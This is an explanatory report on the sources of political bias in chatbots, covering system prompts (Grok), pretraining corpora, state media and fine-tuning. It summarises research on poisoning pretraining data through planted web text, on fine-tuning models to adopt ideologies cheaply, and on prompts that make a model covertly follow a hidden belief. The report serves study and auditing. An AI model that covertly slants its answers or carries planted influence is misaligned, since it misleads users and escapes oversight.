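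The updates up to 11 July had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Accounts of the remaining questions differ. The Decoder writes that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics such as abortion and discrimination, which suggests that those answers stayed where they were. But the *Times*, as quoted by the data-visualisation blog FlowingData (2025), wrote that the answers to about a third of the questions, most of them on social issues, "had moved to the left". heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* also describes a shift and adds that the gap between subject areas had widened. The social answers therefore moved in the opposite direction to the one Musk had asked for, and Grok's position stayed the same on no more than about seven questions.

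Why they moved left is unknown. None of the reported July lines mentions abortion or discrimination. The effect of a general instruction to distrust the media and think independently depends on what the model associates with independent thinking on each subject, and on social questions this may have been a more liberal position. The gender answer shows that answers to individual social questions could still move right. Some of the movement may also be noise, since Kamal and colleagues found that rewording an instruction changes a model's answers to political questions even when the new wording has no political content. The group that moved left has only about 14 questions, so a few chance changes would affect its overall result.

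The test also shows that a prompt's effect can reverse quickly. heise online reports that xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, and that the company undid this within days. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who told the *Times* "It's not that easy to control" and pointed out that Grok was still criticising Musk every day.

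Replaying a prompt doesn't fully reproduce what a user on X would have seen, though, because the live bot also read the surrounding posts, which mattered a great deal on 8 July. The reporters could also use only the prompts they had, which didn't include the one from 14 May.

### Grok without its public prompt

xAI also sells a version of Grok to businesses without the instructions that it gives the public bot. The *Times* put the same questions to this version, which it called "Unprompted Grok", and got much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This comes close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances vary one factor that researchers would otherwise have had to vary themselves. If the business version and the public one use the same weights, the difference between their answers is the effect of the public prompt.

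The comparison is good evidence that much of Grok's rightward slant in July 2025 came from the prompt. The Decoder also concludes that the slant resulted from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison alone can't show this, because a carelessly worded prompt would also make the two versions differ. The case for intent depends on Musk's public complaints and the wording and timing of the edits.

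The neutral answers also don't prove that the weights are neutral. "Similar to ChatGPT or Gemini" compares Grok with other chatbots, and many studies have found that chatbots lean left on social issues. The comparison would not reveal a lean that all these models share. The business version would also look balanced if pretraining had pushed Grok one way and fine-tuning had pushed it back, since both stages shape the weights.

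The business version may also have had a prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the American non-profit's comparison of AI companies, reports that by November 2025 xAI's public collection of prompts included text that the company inserts at the start of API requests to Grok models. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that in Convovo's election study a year later, each request to Grok 4.7 contained about 1,240 tokens of hidden text that the researchers could neither read nor remove. That is enough for several hundred words of instructions, but the text could also be harmless technical material, such as a description of the search tool.

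If the reporters' requests in 2025 contained hidden text of this kind, it was probably there both with and without the public prompt, so the difference between the two conditions would still measure what the public prompt added. But the "unprompted" answers would come from both the weights and the hidden text, and nobody outside xAI could say how much each contributed.

### Detecting a changed prompt from outside

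Outsiders can sometimes notice an edit even if the company doesn't announce it. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that other researchers had designed to find out whether someone had copied a proprietary prompt. An auditor asks a chatbot a fixed set of open questions, several times each, and repeats this at a later date. A second model turns every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor then averages the embeddings from each date, which gives μ₁ and μ₂, and computes how closely the two averages point in the same direction:

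s = cos(μ₁, μ₂)

A value of 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Chance alone will push s a little below 1. To find out how far, the auditor takes each question, pools the answers from both dates, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups and computes s again. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share in which s was at or below its value in the real data. If the p-value is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

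Kröger and Barkett tried this on pairs of prompts, one neutral and one biased, and on control pairs of identical prompts. For religious bias, the test detected 73 of 77 changes in GPT-4o and 76 of 77 in Claude Sonnet 4, with one false alarm in 23 controls for each model. A harder set of prompts gave the model a belief in a political conspiracy theory and told it to let the belief guide its answers without mentioning it. The questions were about politics in general, not the theory. The test still detected all 62 changes in GPT-4o and 61 in Claude.

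They also wrote a conservative Christian version of the long prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4. The test classified all 50 comparisons correctly, 37 with the altered prompt and 13 without it. This shows that the method can work on a real commercial prompt, but because they tried only one altered version, it doesn't show how small an edit the method could detect.

The test is sensitive to changes of every kind. Even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can trigger it, and the result doesn't show which way the answers moved or how far. A new model would probably trigger it too, so an auditor watching Grok on 9 July 2025 would probably have got an alarm whether or not xAI had changed the prompt. At a threshold of 0.05, someone who checks a chatbot every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. The test is best used as a signal that a person should read the answers.

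### Published, hidden and deployer-written prompts

Reading the system prompt would be a simpler way to check for bias, but few companies publish theirs. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts of their main chatbots. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese company Z.ai did not. Anthropic began publishing its prompts in August 2024, nine months before xAI put its own on GitHub, and it logs changes to them. Anthropic's published prompts cover the Claude website and apps but not the API, and they omit the descriptions of tools the model can use.

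Publishing a system prompt discourages blatant slant, because someone will find it. xAI removed the February line about Musk and Trump after users had read it. But a published prompt is useful only if it is the one in use. When xAI explained the antisemitic posts, it quoted an instruction that began "You tell it like it is", and Willison could not find that text in the history of the company's published prompts. xAI was copying its prompts to the public page by hand, and he suggested having the page update automatically whenever a prompt changes.

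About a year after xAI created the page, the *grok-prompts* entry on SourcePulse, a site that tracks public code, listed the last change as six months old and rated the maintainers' responsiveness as "inactive". xAI may not have changed its prompts during those six months, though that would be unusual for the company. If it changed them without updating the page, anyone who studied the published text in that period was studying an old prompt.

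A hidden prompt isn't necessarily slanted, and most of its text may concern formatting, dates and tools. But an outsider who finds a slant in a chatbot with a hidden prompt can't tell whether it comes from an instruction or from the weights. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's AI Code of Practice include the system prompt in a report on the model, but that report is for regulators.

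Many system prompts don't come from the model's developer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write its instructions, as the Future of Life Institute pointed out for Meta and DeepSeek in an earlier edition of its comparison, and businesses that build products on an API usually write their own too. A political party could put a campaign assistant on its website and instruct it to present the party's tax plan favourably. Even if the developer published every prompt it had written, voters using the assistant would have no way to read the party's prompt.

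## Bias learned from pretraining data

The rent-cap example in the previous section began with a default mix of 70 per cent progressive and 30 per cent conservative voices. A system prompt can change that mix for one conversation, but a model first acquires its default during pretraining.

### How word frequencies become answers

Suppose the words "A rent cap is" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed by "fair" 70 times and by "harmful" 30 times. Each time, the training procedure penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot. If the model gives "fair" a probability of q and "harmful" the rest, its average penalty is

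loss(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 0.76 when q is 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.61, when q equals 0.7, the share of "fair" in the corpus. The model now favours "fair" by 0.85 in log-odds, although its training contained only other people's sentences and no instruction about rents. Izzo (2026) explains in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that, for any kind of text, a model that could assign any probabilities would minimise its pretraining penalty by copying the next-word frequencies of the corpus. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) treats this as a strength, because it makes a model's confidence meaningful when the data represent the task well. On a contested question, though, the frequencies only reflect how often people wrote each answer.

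Each document moves the log-odds in proportion to the model's error on it. When q is 0.7, a "fair" document raises them by 0.3 units and a "harmful" one lowers them by 0.7. The 70 increases and the 30 decreases each total 21 units, so they cancel out. Removing one "fair" document would lower the share only slightly, from 70 per cent to 69.7 per cent (69 out of 99), so the slant does not depend on any single document. Nor is it stored in any single weight, because each document changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the same weights also help to predict unrelated text such as recipes and football reports.

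Obscure topics are an exception. If only three documents in a corpus discuss a local by-election and all three support the same candidate, those documents alone determine how often each view of the election appears in the corpus.

Real models follow the frequencies only loosely. Izzo compared probabilities from the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights, with counts from the Pile, the public corpus they were trained on. For about 20 per cent of the test sample, the probabilities matched the counts almost perfectly. The rest included a long tail of large differences, though agreement was generally better in larger models. Most passages of more than a few words occur only once in a corpus, so a model has to generalise from similar ones. Its training data probably doesn't contain a user's exact question about rents, so its answer will depend on newspaper columns, forum posts and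 party programmes that resemble the question in some way.

The share of documents on each side is also an imperfect guide to the model's resulting stance. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in eleven proportions from 0 to 100 per cent. On questions covered in training, the models overrepresented the majority's answers. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data. Pretraining may behave differently from the fine-tuning tested here.

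The style of training text can also affect a model's leanings. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) fine-tuned small base models on sets of 100 short passages about animals. One passage might speak of a "moral duty" to free a trapped animal, while a matched passage mentioned only a protocol for doing so. Moral vocabulary and confident claims strengthened the smaller model's preference for answers that favour animal welfare, while hedged language and concrete sensory description weakened it. A larger model showed mostly the same pattern, but several of the effects were weaker. If this carries over to pretraining, angry opinion pieces could shift a model more than the same number of careful reports that lean the same way.

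### An early experiment with partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the first well-known test of whether partisan text shifts a model's political leaning. They continued pretraining two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news sites, and the same three categories from Reddit. They removed potentially hateful posts to study the effect of ordinary partisan writing.

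Further training on left-wing or right-wing text generally moved the models in that direction on the Political Compass. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the authoritarian side, to −3.03. Most other shifts were small. On average, news moved RoBERTa by 0.64 points on the social axis and 0.90 on the economic axis, while Reddit moved it by 1.60 and 0.61. Training on more text and making more passes through it didn't bring the model near the ends of the scale. Feng and colleagues suspect this is because the original pretraining was much larger.

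The film-review experiment by Kamal and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on neutral text can also change a Political Compass result. Feng's design partly rules out this explanation, since a general disturbance wouldn't shift models' scores in opposite directions depending on the politics of the text. But three of the four average shifts are between 0.6 and 0.9 points, similar to the 0.5 to 0.8 points that Debevc and colleagues could often produce just by changing the language of the questions. Feng's experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

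Feng and colleagues also turned the partisan versions of RoBERTa into detectors of hate speech and misinformation. The left-trained versions were slightly better at detecting hatred of Black and LGBTQ people, while the right-trained versions tended to be slightly better at detecting hatred of white people and men. Each side's versions were more likely to flag false claims from the other side's media. A slant in the pretraining text can therefore affect a program that never gives an opinion, such as one that moderates comments.

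### Counting the politics in open training data

Feng and colleagues chose their partisan text themselves. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled real training data to find out how much partisan text it contains. They used the data behind Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families they chose because their pretraining corpora don't overlap. The figures below come from the latest version of the study.

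Two language models sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, and one of them broke ties. Documents with no political content counted as neutral.

| Training data | Documents analysed | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3, main pretraining) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3, late pretraining) | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
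| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pretraining) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example answers (fine-tuning) | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference data (fine-tuning) | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every row. Political text makes up a smaller share of the fine-tuning data than of the pretraining corpora, but it is more one-sided.

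The ratios depend on how accurately the classifier sorted the documents. On news articles that people had labelled, it found 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones, with an overall score of 0.73 out of 1. It did better on a small set of documents from Dolma, finding 81 and 89 per cent. Since it missed more left-leaning text both times, the true ratios may be higher. Errors on neutral documents are a bigger worry, because about 94 per cent of the Dolma 3 sample is neutral. Mislabelling one neutral document in a hundred would add about 4,500 false entries to the 28,456 the classifier counted as political. Ceron and colleagues therefore made a second estimate without the classifier, using the known leanings of the news outlets in three of the pretraining corpora, and the result was in the same direction.

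They then compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, including migration, the welfare state and environmental protection. For each issue, another language model counted the documents that supported a policy and those that opposed it, and the stance of the data was

(supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

A dataset with sixty documents in favour and twenty against would have a stance score of +0.5. To measure a model's stance, Ceron and colleagues took 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, put each one to the model in 72 wordings and collected 30 answers to each wording. Across all pairs of models and datasets, the data's stance and the model's had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was already 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and its main corpus. For Pythia it was 0.66, which wasn't statistically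 significant, partly because that model gave so many unusable answers.

Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, so even a value of 0.88 is not decisive. The four pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. Falcon's answers would therefore probably match Olmo's data about as well as its own, so the result can't show that a model learned its stances from its particular corpus. Only Olmo 3 has public data for every stage, so the finding that stances keep their direction from the base model to the chat model comes from one model family. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that changing the data would change the model. They want developers to document what their data contain, and don't call for equal amounts of left and right text.

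One rival explanation is that both the data and the models reflect public opinion. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on which researchers had already surveyed Americans. They searched five public corpora for documents about each case, had a language model rate how far each document supported the ruling, and compared the ratings with the answers of eight chat models. For two versions of an earlier Olmo model, the answers correlated with the ratings of their own pretraining corpus at 0.57 and 0.63, significantly more strongly than with the survey answers. But a larger Llama model matched Democratic respondents about as well as it matched a corpus similar to its own, and a multilingual model called BLOOMZ did not significantly match any corpus. The rival explanation therefore fails for Olmo but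 remains possible for the other models.

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured the probability that ten models assigned to political parties' manifestos and speeches in 37 languages, rather than asking the models for opinions. In a ranking of manifestos across ten languages, equal treatment would have given every party family 2 points out of 4. Social democrats got between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalist and radical-right parties got between 0.4 and 0.8. Conservatives also scored above 2, with 2.4 to 3.1, so the pattern looks more like an advantage for large mainstream parties than one for the left. Fine-tuning hardly changed this pattern. A text can also be improbable because of unusual vocabulary or style, so a low score doesn't mean that the model would argue against the party.

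Developers build a chat model by further training a base model, which learned its word probabilities from pretraining data. Even the reward models that score the chat model's answers keep some of the values of the base models they are built from. Researchers disagree about whether pretraining or later training contributes more to the final slant.

### State media in the training data

The balance of opinion in a corpus depends partly on who can publish. A government that controls the press can fill the web with one view and keep others off it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of this influence, five of them about China.

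Researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that others had traced to Chinese government scripts, and nearly 200,000 from a Communist Party study app. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for long passages that also appeared in this collection. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent.

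Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were on other websites, which had presumably copied the text. This helps explain why Li and colleagues, who counted only pages on state outlets' own sites, put state media at just 0.2 per cent of Chinese web data. A filter that blocks official addresses would therefore miss most of the scripted text.

Companies such as OpenAI don't publish their training data, so in the second study Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state-coordinated media in commercial models. They gave the models the first ten words of phrases typical of that media. The models completed between 3 and 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as high a share as for phrases typical of the general Chinese web. Reproducing a ten-word ending is good evidence that the phrase was in the training data, but it doesn't show that the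 phrase influenced the model's opinions.

In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested that influence directly by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and random web pages. They then applied ordinary fine-tuning in English. Almost 80 per cent of the time, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered Chinese-language questions about China's politics more favourably to the government than the base model did. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

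After training on 64,000 documents, the versions gave different answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the one trained on extra web pages answered yes. The one trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

The comparison between scripted and other state-controlled news is the most informative, because both share the same topic, period and language. It suggests that the government's own wording has an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. The figure of almost 80 per cent measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. Llama 2's earlier training also included little Chinese, so a few thousand articles made up an unusually large share of its Chinese training data. The same number of articles would probably have less effect on a model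 trained on a large Chinese corpus.

In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, translated into a common language, without knowing which answer came from which prompt. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3 per cent of pairs. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had put to chatbots and posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

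The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of its language's speakers. In countries with less press freedom, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than their answers in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

The differences between languages could have other causes. People who write in Chinese may think better of their government than people who write about it in English, even without state-scripted news, and a language model would learn that difference too. Waight and colleagues accept that each study on its own has more harmless explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. That seems reasonable for China, where they have both the matching text and the pretraining experiment.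 For the other countries, they have only a correlation with press freedom.

Because the original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, the team repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer ones. The newer models completed the state-media phrases much more often than the older ones. Every model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the extra favourability in the local language tended to be greater where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89). DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was strongly favourable to China in English as well. Text in the training data or a choice made in fine-tuning might explain that.

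Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. They expect it to be strongest where an institution publishes a great deal, repeats its key phrases consistently and writes in a language with little other text online. It could be strong in Uyghur and Belarusian, where Li and colleagues' audit found that state media supply 17.8 and 7.8 per cent of web data respectively, and that government-controlled outlets publish more than half of those pages. A high share isn't always a sign of propaganda, since public broadcasters with editorial independence supply 7.7 per cent of the data in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian.

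### Choosing the text on purpose

Every developer has to decide what to leave out of a corpus, and this changes how often each view appears in it. If 70 pages called a rent cap fair and 30 called it unfair, a filter that removed half of the first group would lower the model's probability of "fair" from 70 to 54 per cent (35 of the remaining 65 pages). This would happen whether the filter was designed to remove opinions about rent or pages with bad spelling.

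Some filters are openly political, such as the one the TildeOpen team built against Russian state propaganda, but most aim at quality. Developers often train quality filters to prefer pages that resemble Wikipedia or have educational value, which would favor whichever side writes more like an encyclopedia. However, filtering doesn't seem to have produced the left-leaning majority in Ceron and colleagues' figures. Dolmino 3, which has stricter quality selection, has a slightly lower left-to-right ratio than Dolma 3, and the two least curated corpora have the highest ratios of the four. Curation was associated with differences in how strongly the data lean on some issues, such as economic policy. The corpora also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

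Xu and colleagues, borrowing from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, compare the engineers who select training data to the religious authorities who decided which books belonged in scripture. The comparison fits in one respect, since neither readers of scripture nor users of a model can see what was left out. A developer who wanted a conservative or progressive model could give less weight to one side's newspapers and call this quality filtering. To detect it, outsiders would need the data, the filter and preferably the discarded pages. The method is slow because the developer has to pretrain the model again to see the full effect. Feng and colleagues warn that removing text to correct a slant risks censorship and the exclusion of some people from political life.

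People outside the company can also try to influence the training text, sometimes openly. A group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians edits Wikipedia articles on subjects such as fast food and animal sentience. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traces how the group's edits affect what language models write about animal welfare, by estimating how strongly each piece of training text affects a given prediction. The editors are advocates, but anyone can read and reverse their changes.

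Text planted covertly in pretraining data is harder to spot. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined whether text that strangers add to other people's websites could reach a training corpus. Such text has to appear on a page, remain when software extracts the words, and pass the developer's filters. They simulated these steps without posting anything on real sites, and estimated that about 0.13 per cent of crawled pages could carry planted text through all three. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a pretraining corpus.

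They then pretrained small models from scratch on data that included a small amount of text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When one token in a thousand came from such text, the largest base model preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of test cases, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples, the figures fell to 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

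These results suggest that planting text in pretraining data is easier than getting a finished chatbot to repeat it. However, the largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, and a preference between aircraft makers may not behave like a political conviction, which also appears in many other training texts. Graf and colleagues' filtering estimate comes from a single public pipeline, and a company with stricter filters might let less planted text through.

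One proposal is for developers to treat visitors' contributions separately from the main text of a page, and for site owners to limit automated posting. Neither measure would stop a government's scripted news, because newspapers print it as their own reporting.

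## Bias from fine-tuning, intended and unintended

Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one aircraft maker in pretraining text, but it mostly faded when they fine-tuned their larger models on ordinary chat examples. Fine-tuning can also add a slant, and it takes far less data than pretraining. In one experiment, fine-tuning a commercial model on 50 answers to questions about office life moved it to the left on unrelated topics.

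### Example answers and rewards

A developer can fine-tune a model on example answers. This training uses the same penalty as pretraining, so the model again moves towards expressing each view as often as it appears in the data. It may also express the majority view somewhat more often than that, as Liu and colleagues' models did.

The other main method is to train the model towards a reward, so that answers become more likely if a reward model scores them highly. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

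new probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

The base probability is the one the model gave the answer before reward training, and Z again keeps the probabilities summing to one. The Apertus formula has the same form, except that β divides the reward there and multiplies it here, so a larger β now gives the reward more influence. When two answers are compared, Z cancels out:

new odds = base odds × exp(β × reward gap)

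Suppose a model calls a rent cap fair three times as often as it calls it harmful. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the exponential equals 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1, so a neutral reward preserves the slant. To even the odds, the reward model has to score "harmful" higher by ln 3, or about 1.10, after scaling by β. If it instead scores "fair" higher by 0.5 on the same scale, the odds rise to about 4.9 to 1, and the share of "fair" answers rises from 75 to 83 per cent. These effects add in log-odds, with 1.10 from the base model and 0.5 from the reward making 1.60.

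Under Bradley–Terry, the usual training rule for reward models, the difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a rater prefers the first answer. A gap of 0.5 therefore means that raters choose "fair" 62 per cent of the time. With β at 1, the model would reach even odds only if 75 per cent of raters preferred "harmful". An evenly split panel would leave the model at 3 to 1, so a model can remain biased even when its raters are balanced.

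Many developers use a shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In theory it leads to the same result as training with one.

### Models trained to take a side

Several research teams have deliberately given models a political slant. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) pushed two small open-weight models left or right with material from social media. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) used answers written by GPT-4 to shift a small Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) aimed for five positions, from progressive left to conservative right, using statements by American politicians.

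| Study | Training data | Hardware | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agiza and colleagues | 9,000 right-leaning or 11,000 left-leaning answers; alternatively 2,800 or 2,300 preference pairs | One A40 graphics card | Five prompts graded by GPT-4; Political Compass |
| Chen and colleagues | About 1,000 answers on one topic, and only 100 in some runs | Two A100 cards for Llama 2; OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 | Questions on other topics graded by GPT-4; Political Compass |
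| Paschalides and colleagues | About 2,100 to 6,800 political answers per position, plus other tasks | One T4 card with 16 GB of memory | Ranking statements; online political quizzes; 1,000 bills in Congress |

Anyone can rent such cards by the hour, so cost would hardly stop a campaign group, let alone a developer. The cost is low partly because Agiza and Paschalides both used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

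All three teams moved their models in the intended direction. It is less clear whether the models acquired broad political positions or learned to imitate partisans. Agiza and colleagues' five prompts cover the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology (the ideology question appears twice in their published list). A model that had only learned to sound like a user of Truth Social, the conservative network that supplied the right-leaning posts, would score highly on all of them. One sample answer looks like poor imitation: the left-trained Mistral model, asked about its ideology, called itself a libertarian and ended with the stray words "can't afford it". The Political Compass covers more topics, and the left-trained and right-trained versions moved in opposite directions on it, which a general disturbance wouldn't explain. But Agiza and colleagues didn't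 test the models on topics excluded from the training data.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a slant trained on one topic spreads to others. They divided their questions into six topics, trained on one, and removed any training question that touched on the other five. GPT-3.5 trained on right-leaning answers about race moved strongly to the right on science. For Llama 2, 100 answers about gender and sexuality were enough to produce a firm slant on race and the economy. The effect on immigration was less predictable, as 100 left-leaning answers about gender moved the model well to the left, while 100 right-leaning ones had almost no effect. The model still shifted when the team mixed 1,000 slanted answers with 52,000 general-purpose ones, so that only about 2 per cent of the data was slanted.

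GPT-4 had written the training answers and graded the results, so the models might only have learned phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave the models the Political Compass, once with the quiz's own scoring and once with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet as the grader. The shifts were in the same directions, so the effect is unlikely to be only a matter of phrasing, although a model can give right-leaning answers on many topics without having a coherent set of views.

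The five-position experiment suggests that models learn which side to take more easily than they learn a precise position. When Paschalides and colleagues only told the models which position to take, the progressive-left and centrist versions were on average 2.44 points apart on the Political Compass. After fine-tuning, the average gap was 7.38 points. But neighbouring positions remained hard to tell apart. The progressive-left and mainstream-left versions differed by about one point on the economic axis, which could easily be due to chance.

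In another test, the team asked the models which bills they would co-sponsor, then placed each model on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right) based on the bills that real members of Congress sponsor. Progressive-left members average 0.11. The three fine-tuned progressive-left models scored between 0.23 and 0.26, close to the mainstream left, while the same models without fine-tuning scored between 0.11 and 0.15 when told to be progressive. On this task, a prompt reproduced the progressive left better than fine-tuning on thousands of examples did. The test also gave the models the party of each bill's sponsor, so some may have chosen bills by party rather than content.

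Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied four small models to find out why a slant spreads between topics. They trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model on each of Chen's six topics and compared the activity of individual neurons, the small computing units in a network. About 4 per cent of neurons differed between the two versions on every topic. Copying the activity of these general neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model moved its answers to the right across topics, whereas copying neurons specific to one topic mainly affected that topic. Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other topics by 20 per cent on average, so they explain only part of it.

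Developers can also deliberately reward balance. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes training on 1,000 prompts. For half of them, a judge model grades the answer's slant from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. A grade of 3 earns 4 points, a grade of 2 or 4 earns 2 points, and a grade of 1 or 5 earns 1 point. If β were 1 and the answers differed in nothing else, the formula would multiply the odds of a balanced answer over an extreme one by e³, or about 20. The reward treats both sides alike, so any slant it introduces would have to come from which answers the judge grades as balanced.

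### Narrow training with wide effects

Companies often fine-tune a model for a specialised job, such as answering staff questions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether such training can change a model's politics. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with dry, factually defensible answers that favoured either free markets or the left's approach. The answers mentioned no parties or politicians, and the data passed OpenAI's moderation check. The model then moved in the matching direction on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, by an average of 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left on a scale of length 1.

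More ordinary business data had similar effects. Training on 62 questions about matters such as pricing and investment produced shifts about three-quarters as large. The 50 answers about office life, written like a human-resources consultant's advice, moved GPT-4.1 to the left by 0.15. They tended to explain individual complaints by the structure of the workplace. Graham and colleagues designed their datasets to carry a slant, but if a company bought similar advice to train a staff helpdesk, the bias would be incidental and the company would probably never think to check for it.

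Even fine-tuning on economics answers written to be balanced moved the model to the right. The original GPT-4.1 may have leaned left on economics, or the "balanced" answers may have leaned right, but the comparison doesn't show which.

Graham and colleagues suspect that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers and then answers as that person. Consistent with this, a version trained to praise classical music like a snobbish professor moved right on transgender issues but left on the environment. At least some of the effect may instead come from shallower associations between words. In questions about physical directions, models trained on right-leaning economics were more likely than the original to choose "right" over "left" and "starboard" over "port", while those trained on left-leaning economics mostly showed the opposite shift.

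The shifts were also smaller in Google's open-weight Gemma 3, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Adding an equal amount of general assistant data halved the left-wing shift in GPT-4.1, and the right-wing shift remained clear in only two of ten subject areas.

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, shows why such experiments need two opposing datasets. Terry trained one copy of a Qwen model to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples for each. Terry expected the southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, but both changed in much the same way, becoming more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. When Terry asked for reasons, the answers were often confused, and one explanation of a rating on abortion read "Shafts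 of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". If Terry had trained only the southern copy, its increased support for gun rights would have looked like an effect of training on southern teams.

Graham's opposing datasets moved the model in opposite directions, so this kind of damage can't explain the main result. Kamal and colleagues made a similar comparison with Gemma. Fine-tuning it to classify politically charged text clearly shifted its social score on the Political Compass, while fine-tuning it on neutral text for the same type of task shifted the score only marginally. Across all their models and tasks, however, political content had no consistent effect.

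### Answers copied from other models

Human experts are expensive, so many developers have a stronger model write the example answers for fine-tuning. If that model has a slant, the model trained on its answers may acquire it, even if neither model's developer wanted that.

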